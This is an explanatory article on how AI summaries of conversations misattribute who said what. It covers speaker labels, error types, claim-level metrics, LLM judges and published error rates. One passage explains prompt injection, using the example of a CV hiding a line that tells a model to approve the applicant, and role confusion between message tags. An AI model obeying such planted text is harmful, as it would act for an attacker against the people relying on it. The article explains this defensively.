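# How reliably AI summaries of conversations record who said what

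## What does it mean for a summary to say correctly who said what?

An AI summary of a conversation is a short text that a language model writes from a meeting transcript, a group chat or an email thread. People read it instead of the original, usually because they missed the meeting or have too many messages to read. Most of these summaries report who said what, such as who objected, who agreed to a date and who has to send the contract by Friday. An attribution is the link a summary makes between a statement and the person or source it came from. A misattribution credits a statement to someone who did not make it, even if the summary reports the statement itself accurately.

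Such summaries are now a common software feature. *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes notetakers that send all participants a recap and a to-do list seconds after an hour-long video call. On 10 November, Google began extending its summaries of long Gmail threads to every adult user of Google Workspace, its suite for firms and schools, with summaries on by default (Google, 2026). The messaging app Viber launched ChatGPT recaps of unread chats in September, according to *Згадати все* (InternetUA, 2026). Viber says almost a third of its users have 20 or more unread messages every day.

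In *A Survey on Dialogue Summarization*, Feng, Feng and Qin (2021) counted nearly 100 papers from the preceding five years, covering customer service and medical conversations as well as meetings, chats and email. They found that methods built for news and scientific articles do not transfer easily to conversations. A conversation has several voices instead of one, its topic drifts, and people keep referring back to things ("that", "she", "the second option") in ways that make sense only if you know what came before.

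An invented exchange about a product launch shows how a summary can go wrong. Priya asks whether the launch can move to March. Tom agrees if legal signs off. Lena, from the legal department, writes that she has approved nothing yet. Then Marcus, an outside supplier, writes that Lena said to go ahead. The next morning, a colleague opens the thread and finds a one-line summary that reads "Lena approved a March launch."

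That is wrong, and Lena may have to explain it. The cause is harder to find, because the words pass through several steps before they reach the summary, and they can be separated from the speaker's name at any of them.

### From the conversation to the summary

In a chat or an email thread, software attaches the sender's account name to each message. This name is a speaker label, which is any name or identifier attached to a message or utterance in the record that the model receives. In written conversations, each label covers a whole message, which can contain several people's words. Feng and colleagues point out that email writers often quote earlier messages, so a paragraph Lena wrote can appear under Marcus's name.

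When several people share one microphone, the recording doesn't label who is speaking. Speech recognition produces the words, diarization splits the recording into stretches of speech and groups them by voice, and speaker identification matches each group to a named person. Both diarization and identification make mistakes, especially when people talk over one another. Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026), in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, tested five commercial setups that combine these steps. In each, a transcription service returned words tagged by voice group, and a second service compared each group with stored voiceprints, which are acoustic profiles of individual voices. A match needed a confidence score of at least 50 out of 100. Without a match, the system created a new voiceprint from up to 30 seconds of the speaker's audio, or left the speaker unknown if there was too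 little usable audio.

Bussewitz reported that many notetakers label speakers only as "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2". These labels may not carry over between recordings, so Speaker 1 on Monday may be Speaker 3 on Thursday. A common accuracy measure, cpWER, is a word error rate that also counts words assigned to the wrong speaker. It matches speakers afresh in each recording, so a system can score well and still fail to recognize the same person from one week to the next. Vispute and colleagues think misattributing a word does a different kind of damage from omitting it, because it can attach a commitment to the wrong person rather than leave a gap in the record.

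Products differ in how much of the labelled record they pass to the model. InternetUA reported that Viber sends OpenAI only the text of unread messages and the participants' names, leaving out older history, media files, links and documents. Suppose the colleague in the March example had already read everything up to and including Lena's message. The model would receive only Marcus's message, with nothing to contradict it.

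A chat model receives the record inside another layer of labels. Its input is a list of messages, each with a role tag that shows whether the text comes from the system, the user, the model itself or a tool. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, defines the role as the field that "specifies the source of each message", but it also describes the user role as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". The words of Priya, Tom, Lena and Marcus could therefore all arrive in one user message, and its role tag would not distinguish between them. Their names are ordinary words in the text, which software splits into tokens, the word-sized or smaller pieces that a model processes. The model has to infer from those tokens which name goes with which lines.

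Models also misread the role tags themselves, treating text as if it came from a different role than the one tagged. Researchers can look for this role confusion with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to read off what the model represents. Prompt injection is text in the material a model reads that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the application. This can work because a language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, with no built-in division between instructions and data. OpenAI trains its models to give quoted text and tool output no authority as instructions, but it concedes that its production models do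 not yet fully reflect the document that sets out this rule.

Marcus's message is a plain sentence about Lena. It contains no instruction to the model, so a filter against prompt injection would have nothing to catch. If he wrote it so that an assistant would present his words as hers, that would be impersonation, which means causing a reader or an assistant to take one's words for another person's. He may equally have written it because he misunderstood a phone call.

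The last step is writing the summary. Feng and colleagues divide summarization methods into extractive ones, which select sentences from the original, and abstractive ones, which compose new sentences, and they rate extractive methods as more accurate and faithful. An extracted sentence can keep its speaker label and its "I", but an assistant that composes new sentences has to replace every "I", "we" and "she" with the right name. It also has to choose whether to write that Tom agreed, suggested or promised, and even perfect speaker labels in the transcript don't determine which verb is right.

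### The four parts of a claim

A summary claim about a speaker has four parts:

- the source, meaning the person who made the statement;
- the kind of statement, such as asked, proposed, promised or reported;
- the content;
- the time at which the person made it.

A summary is faithful if it says only what the source material supports. A claim about who said what is faithful only if a single message in the record supports all four of its parts.

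A single message must support the whole claim because the parts of a false claim can each come from a real message. In "Lena approved a March launch", the name and the word "approved" both come from Lena's own message, although she has approved nothing. The March launch comes from Priya, and the go-ahead comes from Marcus. A checker that looked for each part anywhere in the thread would find them all and accept the sentence.

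Under the rule, a message's meaning can still depend on earlier messages. Tom's reply means little without Priya's question. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) handle this with what linguists call an explicature, the full statement that a sentence expresses in its context. In their example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers "he was 25 years old". The explicature is that George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released, and a checker should compare this statement with the source. The explicature of Tom's reply is that he agrees to moving the launch to March if legal signs off.

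Their test for support also applies to conversations. A pair (*s*, *t*) of a statement and a time is attributable to a set of source passages *P* if and only if a generic hearer, reading *s* relative to *t*, would affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*" with a chosen level of confidence. If *s* is the summary line about Lena and *P* is her message, the line clearly fails the test. If *P* is the whole thread, a hurried reader might accept the line because of Marcus's message.

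Rashkin and colleagues allow *P* to contain several passages, which is sensible for facts about the world. In one of their examples, adding the running times of three films gives 558 minutes for the trilogy. Commitments don't combine this way, so messages from other people, however many, can't amount to an approval by Lena.

Groups often reach decisions over many messages, but the rule can still be applied by splitting the summary's sentence into one claim per person and finding a message for each. "Priya and Tom both want March" needs one message from Priya and one from Tom. The claim about Priya is unsupported, because she asked whether March was possible but never wrote that she wanted it. When a chair closes a discussion with "so we're all agreed", that message supports the claim that the chair announced an agreement. Whether everybody did agree depends on what each person said, and silence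 is poor evidence of agreement.

The kind of statement should be a separate part of the definition because it affects what readers do. For example, they plan around a promise and answer a question. Some software already sorts statements this way. *Speak for Me* (2026), a paper on AI delegates that take part in meetings on someone's behalf, uses a model to list the questions, proposals or requests, and decisions or commitments from a person's past contributions under separate headings.

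Researchers pay less attention to when something was said. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two research competitions, included an experiment in which a language model was instructed to summarize meeting transcripts and preserve who said what. The transcripts had numbered speakers but no start or end times, which the review describes as not critical for summarization. They still showed the order of turns, which is often enough for a single meeting but not for a thread that runs for a week. Lena wrote that she had approved nothing *yet*. If she approves on Thursday, a summary written on Friday that reports her earlier message without its date will mislead readers.

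Not every test of faithfulness covers all four parts. *OSynth* (2026), which evaluates how well AI systems understand meetings, uses an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. It instructs the judge to ignore whether a statement belongs to the right person, since a separate metric measures that. The division is reasonable, but a summary with every name wrong could still get full marks for faithfulness from this judge.

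### Ways to get the March launch wrong

Each sentence in the table below could appear in a summary of the thread, and each fails the one-message rule.

| Summary sentence | What the record holds | Error |
|---|---|---|
| "Tom asked whether the launch could move to March." | Priya asked. | Swapped speakers |
| "The team agrees to March if legal signs off." | Tom alone agreed. | One person's view given to the group |
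| "Priya will move the launch to March." | Priya asked whether it could move. | Question turned into a commitment |
| "Tom agreed to a March launch." | Tom agreed if legal signs off. | Condition turned into a commitment |
| "Lena said to go ahead." | Marcus wrote that Lena said so. | Reported speech turned into direct speech |

Swapping one speaker for another is the most obvious misattribution, and a reader who knows the people may catch it. Attributing one person's view to the group is harder to notice because no individual name is wrong. Here it would also attribute the view to Lena, who wrote only that she had approved nothing.

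A summary can name the right person and still misattribute what they said, by turning a question or a condition into a commitment. "Tom agreed to a March launch" leaves out an "if" and so credits Tom with an unconditional agreement he never gave. A check that only compares names will miss this error. A model that has to be brief can just as easily drop "Marcus wrote that", which turns a supplier's report into a statement by Lena.

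The original summary line, "Lena approved a March launch", most likely arose in this last way, from Marcus's report. It could also have come from Tom's agreement, if the model dropped the condition and swapped the speaker. An error type describes how a sentence differs from the record, and the same difference can have different causes inside the model.

Researchers have published longer lists of errors than this one. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), for example, includes speaker misattribution and "viewpoint distortion", in which a summary presents something a person said as fact. "Legal has approved the March launch" would qualify because it omits who said so, which leaves no attribution to check.

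### The label, the person and the truth

People who complain that a summary got someone wrong may mean that it didn't keep the speaker label in the record, that the label names the wrong person, or that the statement is false. Only the first two complaints are about attribution.

A careful summary of the last message in the thread would be "Marcus wrote that Lena said to go ahead." It names Marcus because the record labels him as the sender. That label is wrong if someone else was using his account or, in a recorded meeting, if the software matched the voice to the wrong person. A summarizer that works only from the text will repeat the mistake.

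A summary can also name the right speaker when the transcript names the wrong one. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* notes that a language model can sometimes correct or compensate for errors in speaker attribution while it summarizes. Suppose a transcript gives Lena's line to Tom, and the model infers from the mention of legal approval that Lena must have spoken. The summary would then be correct about who spoke but would depart from the transcript. That helps the reader when the inference is right, but the model would introduce an error whenever it overrode a correct label.

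The thread can't show whether Lena really told Marcus to go ahead. Rashkin and colleagues keep such judgments out of their framework for the same reason. They test whether a source supports a statement and leave the quality of the source to other methods. Suppose Lena did tell him, on the phone, an hour after writing to the group. "Lena approved a March launch" would then be roughly true, but it would still misreport the thread, because a colleague reading it would not know that the approval rested on Marcus's word and would not think to call Lena.

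## How can misattribution be measured?

For years, researchers scored summaries mainly by comparing them with human-written ones. ROUGE, the usual score, counts the words and word sequences the two share. Suppose the human summary of the March thread reads "Tom agreed to March if legal signs off" and an assistant writes "Lena agreed to March if legal signs off". Seven of the eight words match, so the assistant's summary scores 0.875 out of 1 on single words, even though it credits the agreement to Lena, who was withholding approval.

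This weakness affects real comparisons between systems. *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared three summarizers with a simpler model they were meant to improve on. The three had better ROUGE scores but made more factual errors. Detecting a wrong name requires checking a summary's claims instead of its words.

### Checking one claim at a time

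A tester first splits the summary into single-statement claims. For each claim, the tester ignores the name and checks whether the content appears anywhere in the record. If it does, the tester looks for one message from the named person that supports the whole claim, including its verb and any conditions.

Splitting a summary into claims can introduce errors. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (Sood, Gardiner and Condell, 2026), a study of training data for meeting summarizers, a language model splits each summary under written rules. Together the claims must include everything in the summary, and each must make sense alone, so the model replaces a pronoun like "he" with a name like "Mark". If a summary reads "Tom asked Marcus about the contract, and he promised to send it", the model has to decide who "he" is before anyone checks who made the promise. A wrong guess can create a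 misattribution that the summary's author never made, or hide a real one.

Three numbers then describe the result:

- **Content precision** is the share of all claims whose content the record supports, whoever said it.
- **Attribution accuracy** is the share of correct names among claims that have supported content and name someone.
- **Attribution coverage** is the share of all claims that name anyone.

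If a summary reads "Lena asked for a bigger budget" and nobody mentioned a budget, that is also a misattribution, but it already lowers content precision. Leaving it out of attribution accuracy lets the tester see how often the assistant reported something that was said but credited it to the wrong person.

Coverage matters because an assistant can avoid wrong names by leaving names out. In this invented comparison, Assistant A usually names people, while Assistant B more often uses phrases such as "it was suggested" and "concerns were raised".

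| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 100 | 100 |
| Claims with supported content | 90 | 90 |
| Claims that name someone | 80 | 20 |
| Supported claims that name someone | 72 | 18 |
| Supported claims that name the right person | 63 | 18 |
| Content precision | 90% | 90% |
| Attribution accuracy | 87.5% | 100% |
| Attribution coverage | 80% | 20% |

Assistant B has perfect attribution accuracy, but its readers learn who said something in only 18 cases, compared with 63 for Assistant A. However, Assistant A also credited nine real statements to the wrong people. Which assistant is better depends on whether readers mostly need a rough idea of the discussion or need to know whom to call. A developer who tuned a summarizer for accuracy alone would reward it for being vague about who said what.

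A sensible target is the coverage of a careful human summary of the same conversation, rather than full coverage, since a claim like "The call ended at noon" doesn't need a name. Claims about groups still have to be split by person. If "the team agreed" counted as one claim that names nobody, an assistant could credit a whole department with one person's view without penalty.

### What annotators found in 192 summaries

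*DIAL-SUMMER* is one of the few studies in which people checked summaries for speaker errors as a separate category. Its researchers took 200 conversations between a person and an AI assistant from a public dataset and had Meta's openly available Llama 3.3 70B model summarize each in a paragraph. Two annotators checked each summary for each type of error, and the researchers settled disagreements. They discarded eight poor-quality items, leaving 192 summaries with 835 sentences.

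Five of the ten error types concern speakers and turns. A summary can swap or confuse the speakers, put turns in the wrong order, leave out a turn, assume a speaker's gender or race, or present a speaker's statement as fact (viewpoint distortion). The other five concern what was said within a turn. A summary can connect the wrong items, change the meaning, report words nobody said, add an outside explanation, or omit any detail.

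At most 24% of the summaries attributed something to the wrong speaker. That is the share with at least one hallucination at the level of speakers and turns, a category that covers speaker misattribution, wrongly ordered turns and assumptions about identity, though the annotators found none of the last. Summaries with a misattribution usually had it in only one sentence, most often in the middle.

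The figure comes from conversations in which the speakers were easy to tell apart. Each had two speakers, labelled "Human" and "Assistant", and one mostly asked questions while the other mostly answered. Six colleagues discussing a budget are harder to tell apart. The summarizer is also an older model, and newer ones may do better, so the 24% ceiling is a poor guide to how accurately a current assistant attributes statements in a real meeting.

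It also leaves out some errors that count as misattribution here. The annotators put a question rewritten as a statement under changed meaning, and words that nobody said under "extrinsic conversation". "Tom agreed to a March launch", which drops Tom's condition, would probably count as changed meaning.

Viewpoint distortion appeared in 20.8% of summaries. One summary states that the assistant began looking up a recipe, but the conversation shows only that the assistant said it was doing so. These errors tended to come at the start, because people often open by explaining why they are asking and the summarizer presents the explanation as fact. *DIAL-SUMMER* doesn't count viewpoint distortion as hallucination because it is harmless in casual chats, but does treat it as a problem in conversations such as a customer's with a bank. In the claim-by-claim method, sentences with this error lower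 attribution coverage.

### How well language models find the errors

Human checking is slow, so most testers use an LLM judge. *DIAL-SUMMER* compared four such judges with its human annotators. Each judge received a conversation, its summary, the definition of one error and a few worked examples, then marked whether each sentence of the summary contained that error. The researchers ran each judge five times, combined the answers, and counted a summary as flagged if any of its sentences was marked as containing the error.

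Each judge's score is its balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity (the share of real errors that the judge flags) and specificity (the share of error-free items that it passes). Random guessing gives 50%. The table shows balanced accuracy for whole summaries, in percent.

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker misattribution | 71 | 73 | 70 | 59 |
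| Viewpoint distortion | 78 | 57 | 52 | 57 |
| Wrong turn order | 78 | 73 | 73 | 54 |
| Missed turn | 83 | 60 | 64 | 55 |
| Wrong items connected | 69 | 54 | 53 | 58 |
| Changed meaning | 55 | 52 | 52 | 48 |
| Words nobody said | 63 | 65 | 62 | 50 |
| Outside explanation added | 73 | 73 | 64 | 64 |

Three of the four judges were moderately good at spotting when a summary mixed up speakers. All four were close to chance at spotting changed meaning, the category that includes questions rewritten as statements. The researchers suspect that the models tolerate changes in meaning that the annotators didn't. An LLM judge is therefore more likely to catch a summary that says "Lena agreed" when Tom did than one that says "Tom agreed" when he agreed only on a condition. Readers who know the people involved also tend to miss the second kind of error, so the judge helps them least with the errors they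 most need help catching.

The judges often did worse on whole summaries than on single sentences. On viewpoint distortion, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76% on single sentences and 57% on whole summaries. False alarms could explain the drop, because one is enough to flag a whole summary. If a judge has an independent 10% chance of wrongly flagging each sound sentence, it will wrongly flag about 34% of sound four-sentence summaries (1 − 0.9⁴).

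More detailed instructions helped some models a little. When the prompt listed the specific errors instead of describing hallucination in general terms, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for detecting any hallucination rose from 65% to 68%. GPT-5's rose by one point, and Llama's fell by three.

Earlier automatic detectors were also weak. Zhu, Qi and Lau (2023), in *Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization*, reported an average F1 score of about 0.25 across six error types for the detectors they tried. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors found, and a perfect detector scores 1. F1 isn't comparable with balanced accuracy, so we can't tell from the two studies how much judges improved in between. The judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and anyone using a newer model has to measure its accuracy separately.

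### What a single faithfulness score hides

A judge's verdict also depends on its instructions. Sood and colleagues give their judge a transcript and a list of facts from the summary and ask it to mark each fact as supported or not. If a fact attributes a statement or position to a speaker, the transcript must support the attribution as well as the content. Another rule separates decisions from proposals, so a fact that reports a proposal as a decision isn't supported.

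Under these rules, "Lena agreed to March if legal signs off" fails. The judge in *OSynth*, which ignores speakers, would not mark it down.

*OSynth* scores speakers separately, but its speaker metric measures how often a system gives the same person the same name from one meeting to the next. A system could label Lena correctly in every transcript and then credit her with Tom's agreement in the summary, and neither the faithfulness judge nor the speaker metric would count the error. A third metric checks whether each task is assigned to the right person, which covers "Marcus will send the contract" but not who objected or agreed. For this metric, *OSynth* gave OpenAI's models partial credit for part of a name but required an exact match from Google's Gemini, so a first name alone could earn credit for one system and none for the other.

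Strict rules can also hide misattribution if the judge returns only "supported" or "not supported". For one model that Sood and colleagues trained, about 89% of the facts were supported on a set of staged design meetings. The remaining 11% might be wrong names, wrong numbers or inventions, which need different fixes. A reader who trusted every name less because of that 11% would be overreacting if most of the errors were numbers. The attribution rule also applies only when a fact names a speaker, so a fact worded as "it was suggested" passes that rule.

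A more useful design has the judge report speaker errors separately. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) uses a prompt that covers only these errors. The system first writes one short sentence per speaker, and the judge then lists the errors, giving the wrong speaker and the correct one for each. The judge must identify speakers by their IDs in the transcript, not by names mentioned in the conversation. A tester can use these pairs to tabulate who gets credited with whose words. The table would show, for example, whether most errors credit the manager with what junior staff said, which an overall error rate would not reveal.

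Some scores count claims, while others count summaries. If 3% of an assistant's claims name the wrong person and each summary has ten claims, about 26% of summaries contain at least one wrong name, assuming that the errors are independent (1 − 0.97¹⁰). A vendor could then truthfully advertise 97% accuracy even though users find a mistake in about one in four summaries. The 24% ceiling in *DIAL-SUMMER* is a share of summaries, so it can't be compared directly with a share of claims.

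### Swapping names on purpose

A tester can create errors instead of waiting for them to occur. FacEval, a method Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this with corrupted summaries. It grew out of a study of SAMSum, a collection of made-up messenger chats. Thirty people checked one human summary and four model summaries for each of 150 chats. They found at least one factual error in 36% to 50% of the model summaries, depending on the model, and in about 17% of the human ones. One of the two most common errors was getting the subject or object of an event wrong. The researchers blamed this on the difficulty of working out who did what to whom when the information is scattered over many turns.

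FacEval starts with a correct summary and paraphrases it by translating it into another language and back. It then makes false versions with simple rules. One rule swaps speakers' names. Others swap pronouns, dates, numbers and other named things, or insert or remove "not". The summarizer doesn't write anything. FacEval calculates how probable the model considers each version, given the chat:

score(*S* | *D*) = (1 / *L*) × Σ log *P*(*yₜ* | *y₁* … *yₜ₋₁*, *D*)

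Here *D* is the chat, *S* is a summary of *L* tokens, and *yₜ* is its *t*-th token. The sum runs over all tokens, and dividing by *L* keeps short summaries from scoring higher just because they are short. A model's result for one chat is the share of true–false pairs in which the true version scores higher. With two true versions and six false ones there are 12 pairs, and a model that scores the true version higher in nine of them gets 0.75. The final score is the average of these results over all chats.

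To validate FacEval, the researchers needed models whose quality they already knew. They trained 20 models on between 5% and 100% of the data, and another 21 on data in which they had corrupted varying shares of the chats. FacEval's scores correlated strongly with the models' factual correctness.

This approach has limits as a measure of misattribution. Speaker swaps are one of several corruptions it tests, so a model can handle them badly and still get a good combined score, though a tester could score them separately. The method needs the model's token probabilities, which commercial services don't always provide. It also only compares ready-made summaries. A model can always give "Tom agreed" a higher probability than "Lena agreed" and still write "the team agreed" in its own summary.

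The name-swap test needs only the assistant's normal output. The tester has the assistant summarize a conversation, swaps two names throughout the record, and asks for a new summary. If the first summary read "Tom agreed if legal signs off, and Lena has approved nothing", the second should read "Lena agreed if legal signs off, and Tom has approved nothing". Nobody has to write a reference summary, so a company could run the test on thousands of its own meetings.

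The swap must cover every reference to the two people, including speaker labels, mentions in other people's messages, nicknames, signatures and email addresses, as well as pronouns if the two use different ones. If the tester changes only the labels, Marcus still writes that "Lena said to go ahead", and the record contradicts itself. Changing only the labels can show whether a model relies on the label or the surrounding messages, but a summary that doesn't follow the swap is then not clearly wrong.

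If speakers' names are swapped throughout the record and the summary still attributes a claim to the old name, this suggests that the assistant is relying on something other than the record. For example, it might associate a particular name with being in charge. Some claims will change even without a swap, because models can word the same summary differently each time. The tester therefore needs a second summary of the unchanged record to measure this variation.

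A summary can pass the test and still name the wrong person. For example, if an assistant always credits a decision to whoever spoke last, its summaries will follow every swap but be wrong whenever someone else made the decision. The test measures only whether the names in the summary depend on the names in the record, so finding out whether they are the right names requires checking each claim.

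### Correcting for the judge's own errors

Suppose an LLM judge checks 1,000 claims and flags 3% of them as misattributed. Some of the flags are false alarms, and the judge has missed some misattributions. A tester who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can work out the true rate.

The flagged claims consist of real errors that the judge caught and correct claims that it flagged by mistake:

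flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, the true rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.01 / 0.78, which is about 1.3%. About 13 of the 1,000 claims are misattributed. The judge catches 10 of those and also flags 20 of the 987 correct claims, so two thirds of its flags are wrong.

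Rare errors need a very specific judge because correct claims vastly outnumber wrong ones, and even a small false-alarm rate on so many claims swamps the real errors. With 3% of claims flagged and sensitivity fixed at 0.80, the estimate depends heavily on specificity:

| Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.75% |
| 0.99 | 2.5% |
| 0.98 | 1.3% |
| 0.97 | 0% |

Changing the specificity by one percentage point can double the estimate or reduce it to zero. Sensitivity matters much less. At a specificity of 0.98, lowering sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.60 only raises the estimate from 1.3% to 1.7%.

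To measure specificity this precisely, people have to check many claims. If they check 200 correct claims and the judge passes 98% of them, the margin of error is about two points either way, a range that includes every row of the table. Narrowing the margin to half a point requires checking about 3,000 correct claims, and the estimated true rate would still range from about 0.6% to 1.9%.

The judges in *DIAL-SUMMER* fall far short of this standard. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of them on speaker misattribution, had a balanced accuracy of 73%. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 73%, it would flag 27% of summaries that contained no misattributions. A judge like that can help compare two systems with very different error rates, but it can't distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 3%.

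A judge can also be too lenient and miss errors. Sood and colleagues had two people recheck 741 of their judge's decisions. The two agreed well with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 to 0.84, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On faithfulness, the judge's agreement with them was lower, at 0.57 to 0.63. In 87% to 94% of the cases where the judge disagreed with both people, it had accepted a fact that they rejected. A lenient judge makes a system look better than it is, so the researchers advise reading their scores as upper limits. If such a judge caught 80% of errors and never raised a false alarm, a flagged error rate of 3% would mean a true error rate of 3.75%.

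The correction assumes that the judge performs as well on the real summaries as on the ones used to measure it. That assumption fails if the tester measures sensitivity on artificial name swaps, which are easier to spot than a dropped "if". The judge would then look more sensitive than it is, so the corrected rate would be too low. Measuring the judge on real summarizer errors is safer, although rare errors take a long time to collect.

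For a small test, people can check the flagged claims themselves. In the example above, reading the 30 flagged claims would remove all 20 false alarms. About three misattributions would remain among the 970 claims that the judge passed, and finding them would mean reading most of those claims.

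## How often do assistants name the wrong speaker when the transcript is correct?

Nobody appears to have published how often current assistants name the wrong speaker in ordinary summaries when the transcript is correct. The closest evidence comes from questions about meetings. It suggests that a strong model names the wrong speaker in somewhat under 1% of its answers to hard questions, and that weaker models do so two to five times as often. To measure a model's own errors, researchers give it a transcript with every speaker named and compare its output with that same transcript, so mistakes in speech recognition can't affect the result.

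### From swapped names to plausible guesses

In *CONFIT*, Tang, Nair and colleagues (2021) sorted the errors in dialogue summaries into eight types. One type, "wrong reference", covers pronouns that refer to the wrong person and names used in place of someone else's. In their example, Mohit asked Darlene about a test, but the summary has Darlene asking Mohit. Annotators checked summaries that three models of the time generated for 100 chats and 20 meetings. They found wrong references in 25% to 46% of the chat summaries and 35% to 50% of the meeting summaries, depending on the model.

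Some of these errors are wrong references that don't misreport anyone's words. One summary, for example, implied that a damaged car belonged to the wrong man. Wang and colleagues also objected that the 2021 categories rely on comparing a summary with a human-written one instead of with the chat, and human summaries contain errors too. When they checked summaries against the chats in 2022, as described earlier, they still found errors in over 35% of the model-written ones. In one chat, a grandmother named Winnie tells Freddie that "Nanna has broken her leg", meaning herself. A model's summary said that "Winnie's Nanna" had broken her leg, as if Winnie and Nanna were different people.

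Large language models made fewer errors, and different ones. For *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) had two linguists check GPT-4's summaries of short conversations and those of Alpaca-13B, a smaller open model. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries, and over 30% of the two models' summaries combined, contained something inconsistent with the conversation. In one conversation, the second speaker says "Please call me or send e-mail", but the summary attributes the invitation to the first speaker.

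Ferracane and colleagues then split errors about who is who into two kinds. In summaries by BART, an older model, 95% of these errors were pronouns or nouns that referred to the wrong thing, and 5% credited information to the wrong source. In the newer models' summaries, 58% credited the wrong source. These percentages are shares of one class of error, so they don't measure how many summaries named the wrong speaker. Checking pronouns would probably catch a much smaller share of these errors than it used to.

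The newer models also made more unsupported inferences. About 38% of their errors were plausible but had no direct support in the transcript, compared with 1% of BART's. A reader has little reason to doubt such errors. For example, one summary calls Peyton the daughter of another speaker, Cameron, apparently because Cameron addresses her as "Honey".

Longer transcripts gave similar results at the time. In *TofuEval*, Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) had professional annotators check single-topic summaries of interviews and city council meetings. GPT-3.5 made at least one factual error in 11% to 27% of its summaries, and did worse on topics the speakers had barely discussed. Researchers already associated confused references with older models. *What's Wrong?* (2024), which introduced 200 annotated meeting summaries, used older models to produce severe errors such as these and language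 models to produce subtler ones.

Later models cover much more of a conversation, but the share of their statements that the conversation supports has hardly changed. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, tested 28 models on 1,800 conversations. They split each summary into single facts and had an LLM judge check them. GPT-4o's meeting summaries included 36.5% of the key facts, and GPT-5's included 80.7%. But across all settings, the conversations supported 96.3% of GPT-4o's facts and 96.4% of GPT-5's, and at the same accuracy per fact, a summary with more facts contains more errors.

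GPT-5 did best on meetings, where the transcript supported 98.2% of its facts, and worst on everyday chats, at 93.1%. Summaries in the study averaged about 22 facts. At the meeting rate, about a third of summaries that long would contain at least one unsupported fact if errors are independent (1 − 0.982²²). The score combines wrong names with every other kind of unsupported fact, so it doesn't measure how often GPT-5 named the wrong speaker.

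### How MeetingProbe searches for failures

Microsoft researchers have published a test that counts wrong speakers separately. Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) used it in *Evaluation-as-Search* to build MeetingProbe, a public collection of questions about meetings, with assistants' answers and quality scores. The assistants answered questions instead of writing summaries, but both tasks require reading a transcript and reporting what people said.

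The 20 transcripts come from existing research collections. Six are product design meetings in which four people play assigned roles, such as project manager. Another six are real meetings of research groups, with four to eight speakers each, and eight are parliamentary sessions with 7 to 105 speakers.

A fixed list of questions can miss an assistant's weaknesses, so the researchers built a system that looks for them. In each round, a planning model chooses ten kinds of reasoning to test, such as recalling who said something or putting events in order. A second model reads the transcript and writes a question of each kind that a participant might naturally ask. Filters remove questions that can't be answered from the transcript or that closely resemble earlier ones. The assistant answers the rest, an LLM judge scores the answers, and the planning model uses the scores to choose the next ten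 kinds. After 20 rounds, the assistant has answered up to 200 questions about one transcript.

The researchers restrict what each model receives. The planner gets only past questions and scores, not the transcript, so that it doesn't focus on a few striking passages. The judge gets the transcript, the question and the answer, but no information about the weakness the question was meant to expose.

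To keep the search from returning to the same weakness, the planner receives a score for each kind of reasoning:

score = *r* + √(ln *N* / *k*)

Here *r* is the share of questions of that kind that the assistant has failed, with near misses counting half. *N* is the number of questions asked so far, and *k* is the number of that kind. If the system has asked 100 questions and two kinds both have an *r* of 0.2, a kind tried 25 times scores 0.63, while one tried five times scores 1.16 and looks more worth exploring.

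In a trial on five transcripts, the full system produced failures on 7.1% of questions, compared with 2.9% when the kinds of reasoning were chosen at random rather than by the planner. Removing only the score lowered the rate to 6.2%, a difference that chance could explain.

The judge rates each answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and for completeness. An answer fails if either rating is 3 or lower, so an accurate answer can fail for leaving out something important. The published collection contains 3,009 answers, of which 1,047 are failures and 1,962 are good answers to demanding questions. It omits most of the good answers, so these counts can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The rates below cover all the questions asked, about 3,400 per assistant judging by the failure counts.

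### Wrong speakers and invented commitments

Khairy and colleagues tested three OpenAI models and sorted the failures into eight categories. Speaker misattribution, which covers any statement, proposal or objection credited to the wrong participant, was the third most common, at 16% of failures. Overconfident paraphrase, in which the assistant turns vague words such as "this" or "too great" into a definite claim, accounted for 27%. Unjustified counts, such as "all three constraints" when the meeting mentioned two, made up 17%.

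Multiplying each assistant's failure rate by the share of its failures in which it named the wrong speaker gives an estimate of how often it made that mistake.

| | GPT-5.2-chat | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that failed | 5.2% | 10.1% | 15.3% |
| Share of failures that were speaker misattributions | 10.7% | 13.5% | 19.5% |
| Estimated answers with the wrong speaker | 0.6% | 1.4% | 3.0% |

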